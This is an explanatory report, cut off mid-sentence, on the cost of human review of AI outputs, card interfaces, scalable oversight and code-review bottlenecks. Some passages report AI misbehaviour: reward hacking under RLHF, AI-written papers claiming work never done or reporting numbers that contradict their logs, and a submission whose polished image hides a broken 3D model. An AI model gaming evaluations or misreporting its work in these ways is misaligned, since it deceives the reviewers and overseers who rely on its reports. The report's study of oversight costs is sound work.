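# The Cost of Human Evaluation of AI Outputs and How Interface Design Can Lower It

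## Who checks AI outputs, and what a card is

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people judge what an AI system has produced. They may mark an answer right or wrong, pick the better of two essays, or check a booking before paying for it. Developers use these judgments to train and measure language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Ordinary users make the same kind of judgment whenever they accept or reject a result. In this report, "reviewer" means anyone who makes these judgments, whether a paid rater, an expert grader or the user who asked for the work.

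Judging an AI output takes time, often expertise, and usually money, which together make up its evaluation cost. This cost is small for a paragraph but much larger for a long report, a program or a record of everything an AI system did on a computer. Designers have begun to put the main points of such work on a few short cards. What a card has to achieve depends on who is checking the output and why.

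### Raters, graders and users

Paid raters supply the judgments behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making language models behave as people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good human-written answers. Raters then compare two or more of the model's answers to the same prompt and choose the best, because comparing answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

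A simple formula usually links choices to scores. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and three points about 95%. Training fits the scores to the choices raters made, so a mistake that raters regularly overlook is scored as if it were a merit. The last stage can then amplify it, as the language model drifts towards answers that score well without being good. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, and in practice such answers are often repetitive, wordy or exaggerated in style.

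Developers have moved part of this work to machines. Another language model can make the comparisons, and software can check mathematics and code directly, though not tone or helpfulness. People are still involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists paid workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour.

For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) uses this case to argue that the rating screen affects both the quality of the feedback and the speed of collecting it, yet researchers too often treat it as an implementation detail.

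Expert graders, by contrast, usually judge finished work in order to measure a model. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, uses tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human professionals. Besides correctness, they often weighed structure, style, format and relevance. Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, so even an expert's verdict depends partly on taste.

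Open research problems have no reference answer to grade against, so Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had experts do part of the judging before the papers were written. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI systems then wrote 135 papers, and an AI judge checked each paper, its code and its logs against the conditions. No paper met them all. The judge found a breach of integrity in 114 papers, most often a claim of work the AI had never done, a mismatch between paper and code, or a number that contradicted the logs. Someone who read only the paper would have had little chance of catching the contradicted numbers.

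The remaining reviewers are users of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A user has no rubric and no second answer to compare, only a result and perhaps a trace, the running record of the agent's reasoning and actions. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work to catch errors and wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, but most found the traces illegible. One participant without a technical background could not evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." How users respond also seems to depend on what the agent asks them to review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the programming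 agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

### Scalable oversight

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for unaided people to judge. The two parts of that definition have separate histories, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues focused on scarcity, asking how to train AI systems well with limited human oversight. The emphasis later moved to ability, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

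Yet one of the tests in that 2022 work made a task hard through length alone. Participants had five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Any college-educated English speaker could have managed the questions with enough time, but four of the five participants answered only 49% correctly without help. (The fifth reached 89%, and Bowman and colleagues left that person out of the results.) On this test and another, made of specialised exam questions, participants who could question an AI assistant beat the assistant's score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The groups were tiny and the assistant was a 2022 model, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the design still shows that time can be the only thing a reviewer lacks.

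Bodkin and colleagues think this shortage will come first, with the volume of AI output threatening to overwhelm human oversight long before AI can produce work that experts cannot understand. *LLM Wardens* (2026) names both the volume of output and the complexity of the tasks in its account of scalable oversight. The distinction matters for interface design because a shorter presentation can save a reviewer who understands the subject a lot of reading, but does much less for one who could not judge the work even with plenty of time.

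### Correct, but wrong for the person

A reviewer may have both the time and the skill and still approve a mistake. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026), a study of how to show users the options an agent did not take, describes a teacher planning a school trip to an aquarium. The teacher asks an agent what tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults, checks the price against the aquarium's website, sees that it fits the budget and tells the agent to buy. On the day of the trip, the school owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that every pupil was a state resident.

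The price was correct for the request as the teacher had worded it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call such an output task-valid, and call it user-valid only if it also fits the person's own circumstances and preferences. The teacher checked the price against its source, but this did not reveal the problem because the two matched. The request had left out where the pupils lived. The teacher could have included this but had no reason to think of it, and had mentioned the children's ages only because child tickets are usually cheaper. A more capable agent would not necessarily have done better, because an agent that always finds a task-valid answer can still miss what a particular user needs.

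Paid raters and expert graders are poorly equipped to catch this sort of error. A rater who has never heard of the school can confirm only that the price is on the website. The *GDPval* tasks largely avoid the problem by putting the full context into the prompt, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out the context often takes effort in real life. High marks from experts on precisely specified tasks are therefore weak evidence that a user can accept an agent's work without reading it.

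### A trip plan on five cards

In a longer example, invented along with its prices, the teacher asks an agent to plan the whole day for the same 50 pupils and six adults, with a budget of $2,000. The agent returns a 3,000-word document with a timetable, a coach booking, tickets, lunch, supervision groups, a list of risks and a letter to parents. That document is the full text, the complete output that a reviewer would have to read to see everything. For other tasks, the full text may include code or the record of an agent's actions.

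Above the document the teacher sees five cards of 40 words each. A card is a short, separate item on the screen that states one choice or finding from a longer output. Two of them read:

> **Tickets.** The plan books 50 pupil tickets and 6 adult tickets in advance through the aquarium's school desk. It prices every pupil at the state-resident rate of $12 and every adult at $18, for an admission total of $708.

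> **Transport.** The plan is to hire one 57-seat coach for the whole day at $950. The coach leaves the school at 8:45 and the aquarium at 2:30, so pupils return at 3:15, fifteen minutes before school ends.

The other three cards give the date, the lunch arrangements and the size of the supervision groups. All five cards total 200 words, a fifteenth of the plan's length. A link under each card opens the matching paragraph of the plan and the web page the agent relied on. Reviewers see a short version first and can open the evidence or the full text if they want it, which designers call "details on demand".

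Most of the decisions an agent makes while writing such a plan don't need a card. Few teachers would mind which greeting it picks for the letter to parents or how it orders the headings. A consequential choice is one that the request did not settle and that would change whether the person accepts the result. This depends on the person as much as on the plan. The resident rate is consequential for a school near a state border with some pupils living on the other side. If all the pupils live in the state, the rate makes no difference, and a card about it would waste the teacher's attention.

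The extractor is the program, usually a language model, that picks the choices out of the full text and writes the cards. Pu and colleagues built one into Sidecar, a panel that sits beside an agent's chat window. Its "decision cards" name choices the agent made that the user's prompt did not specify. In their illustration, a product manager asks for an app to organise shared meals, and a card shows that the agent has settled on a formula for the number of dishes per guest. She can open the card to see the code that contains the formula, then consider whether this was what she had in mind, which is hard to do from a trace she cannot read.

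### Two ways to miss an error

Suppose some pupils do live across the border, and a paragraph near the end of the trip plan includes a behind-the-scenes tour up a steep staircase, although one pupil uses a wheelchair. Both choices are wrong for this school, and the teacher can miss each of them, for different reasons, if she reads only the cards.

The tour has no card, and none of the five cards mentions a staircase, so the teacher can't learn about it from them however carefully she reads. This is a failure of coverage, the probability that a consequential choice gets a card. The resident rate does have a card, but the term "state-resident" is in the middle of a sentence about prices, and a teacher thinking about the budget may look at the $708 and move on. If she does, the failure is one of noticing, the probability that a reviewer shown the card for a wrong choice recognises that it is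 wrong.

The two probabilities multiply. If the extractor makes a card for 80% of wrong choices, and reviewers recognise half of the wrong choices they see on cards, then a reviewer who reads only the cards catches 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. (These figures are also invented.) Clearer wording might help reviewers recognise more of the wrong choices on cards, but even if they recognised all of them, they would catch only 80%, because the other 20% have no cards. The 40% should be compared with what the same teacher would have caught in the full text, which would not be 100% either. The teacher could miss the staircase, for example, because it appears in the last few hundred of 3,000 words.

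If she approves the plan, she has overrelied on the agent. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, or wrong for this person. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is something people do, unlike trust, which is something they feel. A teacher who distrusts the agent but approves a wrong plan because her next lesson starts in four minutes overrelies just as much as one who approves it because she admires the agent. Her overreliance would show up in a record of the wrong plans she accepted, but not in a questionnaire about trust.

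The opposite mistake is underreliance, which means rejecting output that is right. It wastes time, as when the teacher doubts the price on the coach card and spends an evening finding the same coach at the same $950. A design that made every card look alarming would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Researchers therefore aim for appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A fair test of cards has to include both good and bad plans and count how many of each the reviewers accept.

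## What it costs to read a long response and to scan cards

A reviewer who accepts or rejects a long output has usually done four kinds of work. She reads it, finds the claims that matter, checks them against something outside the output, and judges whether the whole is acceptable. The teacher with the 3,000-word trip plan reads all of it, including the timetable and the letter to parents. She decides that the ticket rate needs checking, unlike the greeting in the letter, and compares it with the aquarium's price page. She then judges whether the parts of the day fit together. A lunch booked for 2:15 and a coach that leaves at 2:30 may each look fine alone, but together they leave too little time to eat.

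Cards mainly reduce the time spent reading and finding things. Good links can also speed up checking, but judging may get harder because the teacher sees the choices one at a time. How much time a card design can save therefore depends on how the reviewer's time is divided among these tasks. The length of the output is a poor guide to this, since a one-line formula can take longer to verify than ten pages of familiar facts. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper about researchers who use AI, evaluation time depends on how novel the material is, what evidence exists, how much the reviewer knows and what happens if she relies on it.

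### Reading

Reading is the easiest part to quantify. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Many textbooks give 300 as the norm, but that figure comes largely from short, easy passages. At 238 words a minute, the trip plan takes 12.6 minutes to read, and most adults would take between about 10 and 17.

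A reviewer at work may well be slower. In one experiment that Brysbaert cites, people read easy texts at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. In another, students finished a textbook chapter in 34 minutes under observation, while students who read it at home reported taking 69 minutes and understood it no better. Attention also drifts, so a reviewer who spends thirteen minutes on a plan won't be attending to it the whole time. When researchers interrupted readers to ask what they had been thinking about, it was something unrelated to the text 36% of the time for easy texts and 42% for difficult ones.

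Skimming the plan for ideas would take the teacher seven minutes, and scanning it for particular words would take five, at the speeds the reading researcher Carver proposed in an older theory (450 and 650 words a minute). Brysbaert accepts that scanning differs from reading but found no evidence for the rest of Carver's separate speeds. Scanning also works only for someone who knows what to look for, and a teacher who has never thought about residency won't scan for the word "resident". She could read five cards of 40 words in about 50 seconds at the ordinary reading speed, without skimming.

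### Finding and checking

The effort needed to check a claim varies far more than reading speed does. Annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test of false claims by language models, judged roughly 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds, which is too fast to open and read a web page. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators judged each of 1,913 claims against web pages, at about $7.50 per claim. That figure leaves out most of the searching, because software had already collected about nine candidate pages for each claim. For 29% of the claims, the pages did not show whether the claim was true or false.

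The answers in that study contained 11.3 claims on average, so if each check took three minutes, one person would need 34 minutes to check a whole answer. But only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and most of the rest were background. A reviewer who could pick out that quarter at a glance could check it in eight and a half minutes. This saving is the main economic reason to find the important claims for reviewers, but it assumes that someone can tell in advance which claims are important, and the resident rate in the trip plan would have looked like background.

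*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how long it takes people to find the doubtful points in a long response themselves. For each of two long AI-written answers, 18 participants made five checks and then wrote a note for whoever took over the work. In one answer, each sentence had a label estimating how well supported it was (low, medium or high). The other came with a ranked list of doubtful points, each with an explanation of what might be wrong. The list cut the average time for the whole task from 29 minutes to 22, and the time for a single check from 3.5 minutes to 2.65.

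The list also changed what people checked. With sentence labels, participants spent 1.75 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 0.13 with the list. However, several participants worried that they might overlook errors in the unmarked text. One said of a wrong sentence outside the list, "there is no way I would verify that sentence."

### Judging the whole

Judgment is hard to time separately because people judge while they read, but some studies allow a rough estimate by subtraction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators read pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six dimensions, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. At Brysbaert's figure of 260 words a minute for fiction, the reading alone should take about three and a half minutes, which leaves less than two for the ratings. Individual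 annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. At the fastest median, an annotator would have to read 500 words a minute to finish both stories, even with no time for rating, so a few of these judgments may have been made without reading the stories in full.

Longer and more specialised outputs cost much more to evaluate. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts an average of $31 an hour to read and rank three AI-written research reports on the same question. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and so cost about $25. In a more detailed task, the experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated how fully each report covered the question and checked a sample of five to eight central claims per report. *ReportLogic* (2026) gives a cost of about $28 for each detailed comparison of the logic in two reports.

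The most expensive reviews are of professional work. For OpenAI's *GDPval* test, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. An expert's first grading of a task, which included learning the request and its reference files, took an average of 109 minutes, or $86 at typical wages. Doing the same task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361, so that first review cost roughly a quarter as much as the work itself.

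OpenAI also trained an automated grader for the same comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Graders with similar agreement rates can still make different mistakes, and Patwardhan and colleagues continue to recommend human experts.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and data dashboards. Its reviews were much quicker than those in *GDPval*, even though the average project had taken a professional nearly 29 hours. Evaluators were asked to spend at most 20 minutes deciding whether an AI's work was as good as the professional's, and took 11.4 minutes on average. For comparing two AI systems, the limit was 30 minutes and the average was 17.4. Each verdict combined three evaluators' judgments, so a single pass or fail used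 about 34 minutes of human time.

The evaluations were probably fast largely because the work was poor. The best AI system at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects, more than a third of the submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. An evaluator can quickly reject an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is also easier when nearly everything fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and they suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations, so better AI work will probably take longer to judge.

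That prediction matters more now than it did in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the same projects less than a year later. The organisation also built an automated judge and tuned it on older models until its overall pass rate matched that of human evaluators. But on two newer models, the judge passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%.

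One of GPT-5.5's submissions suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D file in the right software. The picture takes a second to look at, and a card showing it would have looked excellent.

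### Paying for judgment once

Evaluators can spread some of this effort over many outputs. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that turns recorded doctor-patient conversations into updates to the medical record. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics, which are weighted lists of what a good note about a particular case must contain, and a language model scored notes against them. To test each rubric, the researchers took the notes that the clinician who wrote it had picked as the best and the worst, and scored each three times. They accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

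The clinicians spent 919 hours and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. Very little of that time went to reading the conversation, since the median transcript had 419 words and takes less than two minutes to read. The rest went to the patient's history, the competing notes and deciding what mattered. But a rubric can be reused. The researchers tested seven versions of the system with ten notes per case, so each rubric in use was applied to 70 notes, at a clinician cost of about 42 cents per note.

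A language model wrote rubrics for the same cases at $0.02 each. For the first four versions of the system, its rubrics ranked notes less like a clinician's than another clinician's did. For the last three, they matched or slightly exceeded the agreement between clinicians. Shah and colleagues put part of this down to the notes themselves: most had become good, so clinicians had less to agree about. (The company that makes the system funded the study and employs several of its authors.)

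The teacher can't spread the effort of evaluation this way, because she will review one plan for one trip, and the facts that make it right or wrong for her pupils will be different next time. Anything that reduces her effort has to work on a single output.

### What review does to the savings from AI

Review can use up most of the time that AI appears to save. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time taken by an expert who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result, and does the job herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is the model's time, plus the review time, plus the time to do the task herself multiplied by the chance that she has to. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as a person, but after including review and redoing failed work, the expert finished only 1.12 times as fast as she would have alone. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of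 its comparisons with human work, she would have finished sooner working alone.

By the same arithmetic, halving the 109-minute review and changing nothing else would raise the speed-up with GPT-5 from 1.12 to about 1.32. If the expert still spent 109 minutes confirming each result, even a model that never failed could make her only about 3.6 times as fast. Models have improved since then, and review takes up a larger share of the remaining time when their work needs fewer repairs.

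This calculation assumes that the expert always recognises inadequate work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields can far exceed all the other costs. When they asked other experts to rate GPT-5's work on the tasks it had lost, about 3% of the ratings were for work that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Saving an hour of review may not make up for missing one of these mistakes.

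### The trip plan, in dollars

The trip plan can show how time and missed errors trade off. All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to follow.

Suppose the teacher reads the full text in 13 minutes and spends 8 minutes checking, enough for two or three checks at the pace Mei and colleagues recorded. She catches 60% of wrong choices. With cards, she spends 1 minute scanning and 4 minutes checking. If the cards cover 80% of the wrong choices and she notices 70% of those, she catches 56%.

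Her time is worth $1 a minute, or $60 an hour, which is between the $31 that Hwang and colleagues paid and the $100 that Shah and colleagues assumed. The full review costs $21 and scanning the cards costs $5, so the cards save $16 per plan.

Suppose that one plan in five contains a wrong choice, and that each one the teacher misses costs the school L dollars. With the full text she misses 40% of wrong choices, so the average loss per plan is 0.2 × 0.4 × L, or 0.08L. With cards she misses 44%, which raises the average loss to 0.088L. The cards therefore add 0.008L in missed errors but save $16 in time, and these balance when L is $2,000. Cards are cheaper overall if L is lower than that, but the teacher should read the plan if it is higher.

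An $80 surcharge at the ticket desk and a $950 coach booked for the wrong day are both well below the threshold. A child falling on the steep staircase would be more serious. So would a child in a wheelchair having to wait at the bottom while the class goes up, though that harm is hard to measure in dollars.

If a miss costs less than about $45, the teacher should approve the plan without reading it. This takes none of her time, and the expected loss of 0.2L is less than the cost of using the cards. With these inputs, the cards are the best choice when a miss costs between about $45 and $2,000.

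### The general formula

For any way of reviewing an output, the expected cost is:

**expected cost = (w × t) + (p × m × L)**

Here w is the reviewer's wage per minute and t is the number of minutes she spends. p is the probability that the output contains a wrong choice, m is the probability that she misses it, and L is the loss if she does. If she reads only the cards, m is 1 minus the product of coverage and noticing.

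To find the break-even loss between two methods, divide the money saved on time by the extra probability of a costly miss:

**break-even L = w × (minutes saved) / (p × increase in m)**

For the trip plan this is $16 / (0.2 × 0.04), or $2,000. The result depends heavily on the quality of the cards, as the table shows. Every row assumes 5 minutes for cards and a full review that takes 21 minutes and catches 60%.

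| Coverage | Noticing | Wrong choices caught with cards | Cards are cheaper until a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 63% | no limit |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% | $2,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | $400 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 28% | $250 |

In the first row, the cards catch more than the full text does, so they are cheaper however large the loss. In the last row, coverage has fallen by half and the threshold has dropped from $2,000 to $250. The loss from the wrongly booked coach is now above the threshold, so reading the full text is cheaper in that case.

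The assumption about the full text matters just as much. If a careful reader caught 70% of wrong choices instead of 60%, the original threshold of $2,000 would fall to about $570. If she caught only 50%, perhaps because her mind wandered as often as readers' minds did in Brysbaert's review, cards that caught 56% would be the better choice however large the loss. Because a few percentage points decide which format is better, measured error rates for both are more useful than guesses.

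The break-even loss rises as agents improve. If one plan in twenty contained a wrong choice, instead of one in five, the break-even loss would be $8,000. This loss also rises with the reviewer's wage, because each minute saved is worth more. At $100 an hour, the original $2,000 becomes about $3,300. Experts who review the work of reliable systems therefore gain the most from cards, provided that the remaining errors are no more expensive than the ones eliminated.

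The formula omits good plans that the teacher rejects by mistake, though one could add the probability of a false alarm times the cost of redoing the work. It also assumes that a plan has at most one wrong choice, and it uses a single average loss, as if minor and serious mistakes were equally likely to get a card. An extractor that reliably produced a card for the ticket price but never for the staircase could have decent average coverage and still miss the most serious mistakes.

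### Why a stopwatch isn't enough

Time saved is, on its own, almost useless for judging whether a review tool is any good, though designers like to report it because it is easy to measure. Approving the trip plan unread saves all 21 minutes but catches no mistakes. Replacing the plan with a single card with the words "Your trip is ready" would save nearly as much time. If reviewers finish sooner with cards, they may have found the important choices faster, or they may have stopped checking.

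In the table, cards with coverage of 0.8 and cards with coverage of 0.4 both take the teacher five minutes, and she may feel equally well informed by either, since she can't see what is missing. If a missed mistake costs $1,000, the expected cost of a plan is $93 with the better cards, $101 if she reads everything, and $149 with the worse cards.

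## Why evaluation cost limits oversight at scale

Suppose a travel company's agents produce 1,000 plans like the teacher's each day, and a person needs 21 minutes to review each one in full. Reviewing them all would take 350 hours, a full day's work for about 44 people. With cards that take 5 minutes to review, it would take about 83 hours, or about 10 people. At $60 an hour, the daily bill would fall from $21,000 to $5,000.

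Cards cut the work by a fixed factor of about four, but agents can go on producing more. If the company's output doubled every six months, it would need 44 reviewers again after about a year, even with cards. With only 10 people reading in full, about 230 plans a day would get a review and 770 would not. A company in this position can add reviewers, hurry them, leave some work unread or give some of the reading to machines. (If the judgments also train a model, it learns from the hurried ones too.)

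### Two cost curves

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. Every task in its model has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on human time, experience gained by doing the work, and how long it takes to learn whether a result was good. People can check a chat reply, a picture or a few lines of code in seconds, and the paper gives this as the reason these products caught on first.

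The two costs divide all work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

As automation gets cheaper, more work moves into the top row. Catalini and colleagues call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap". This gap determines the verifiable share, which is the part of agents' work that people can confirm is good. The rest may only look good, so the paper treats people's capacity to check work as the limit on the real value AI can deliver.

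Firms may still deploy work from the Runaway Risk Zone, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the harm. Suppose a missed error in one of the trip plans does $1,000 of damage, of which the travel company pays only $40. If one plan in five contains an error, sending plans out unread costs the company an average of $8 each. Reviewing them with cards that catch 56% of errors would cost it $8.52 each, including the reviewer's time. The company saves 52 cents a plan, or $520 a day, by checking nothing. Counting everyone's losses, however, an unread plan costs $200 and a plan reviewed with cards costs $93, so skipping review leaves society as a whole $107,000 a day worse off. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms pay for such harm, which would reverse the company's choice.

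Much of this theory rests on the assumptions that one cost falls exponentially and that biology limits the other. A widening gap between them follows almost automatically. The paper also predicts that expert reviewers will become scarcer, because AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to judge. But it doesn't treat the cost to verify as fixed. It calls for better tools for observing agents and for training people to check them better. Cards are one attempt at such a tool.

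### A company that doubled its output

Software development is a good place to test the theory because every change and review leaves a dated record. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before merging them into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

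He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI tools. To account for wider trends, they also tracked colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

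The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, and approved about half without comment throughout.

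These shares fell while the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. Together, the figures imply that people commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, while the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Changes that still got a human comment also took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of these took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. All these times include waiting, so they don't show how long reviewers spent reading.

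The strongest evidence against a bottleneck is that the company's output doubled anyway. The company achieved this by letting more changes skip the review queue, and the available signs of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. Perhaps many of the skipped reviews would have caught few problems.

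But these signs would not reveal outages, security holes or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. They also describe the company as close to a best case, with many new repositories and no limit on AI tool spending.

Automated work also gets lighter review outside this company. Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. For contributors they call "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were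 in use.

### What happened at hundreds of firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. It assumes that the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million events, including code changes, calendar entries and completed tasks. A November revision covers 655 firms and uses data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the revision's results.

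| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | no significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | longer | +56.1% |

Much of the extra code therefore did not become extra finished work. In the November figures, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%.

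These firms responded differently from the company with the doubling target. People still did most of the reviewing, and did it more thoroughly, although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Days earlier, Woodruff had written that most teams barely looked at AI code before approving it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the revision. He still suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. The other company's target may also have contributed to the difference, since counting merged pull requests gives people a reason to approve them quickly.

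Hiring can shorten a queue like this only slowly. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Real reviewers often aren't interchangeable, unlike the 44 in the travel example.

Steps other than review could also hold back finished work. *New Research from Harvard & Jellyfish*, Jellyfish's post about a preliminary version of the study, also lists requirements, design decisions, testing and deployment. It reports that pull requests were moving faster at the time, the opposite of the later finding. The August version may explain part of the difference, because it ties the review bottleneck to agents that can carry out long tasks, not to the earlier assistants that suggested code as people typed. The O'Reilly article *coding was never a bottleneck* argues that product decisions, quality checks and compliance limited software releases all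 along. But it cites Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, who says that verification, code review and security now slow her team more than writing code does.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar loss between code and finished products among more than 100,000 developers. The most autonomous tools brought the total increase in coding activity to 180%, but the gains shrank sharply on the way to a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If A is AI effort, H is human effort and both carry equal weight, a standard formula with this elasticity is:

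**output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, raising A to 2.8 while H stays the same increases output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, and human effort here includes design and testing as well as review, so the formula doesn't isolate how much of the loss is due to review.

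In Chen and Stratton's model, which isolates the effect of review, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. Woodruff worries about how firms will pursue the larger increase. They could help people understand changes faster, or they could let more changes through without anyone understanding them, and approval times would fall either way.

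### Letting machines read first

The main alternative to making human review cheaper is to do less of it. Automated tests and AI graders check the outputs first, and people read only what remains. For a trip plan, a simple program can confirm that the prices add up to less than $2,000 and that the coach has enough seats. A language model can look for problems that are harder to define, such as a lunch break that is too short.

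Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, work out what such a filter should aim for when AI produces many attempts at a hard problem and few are valid. Accuracy is a poor goal. If only 5% of attempts are valid, a filter that rejects everything is right 95% of the time and finds nothing. They instead cap the share of valid attempts that the filter may reject, and then have it reject as many invalid ones as possible. The benefit to the reviewer is:

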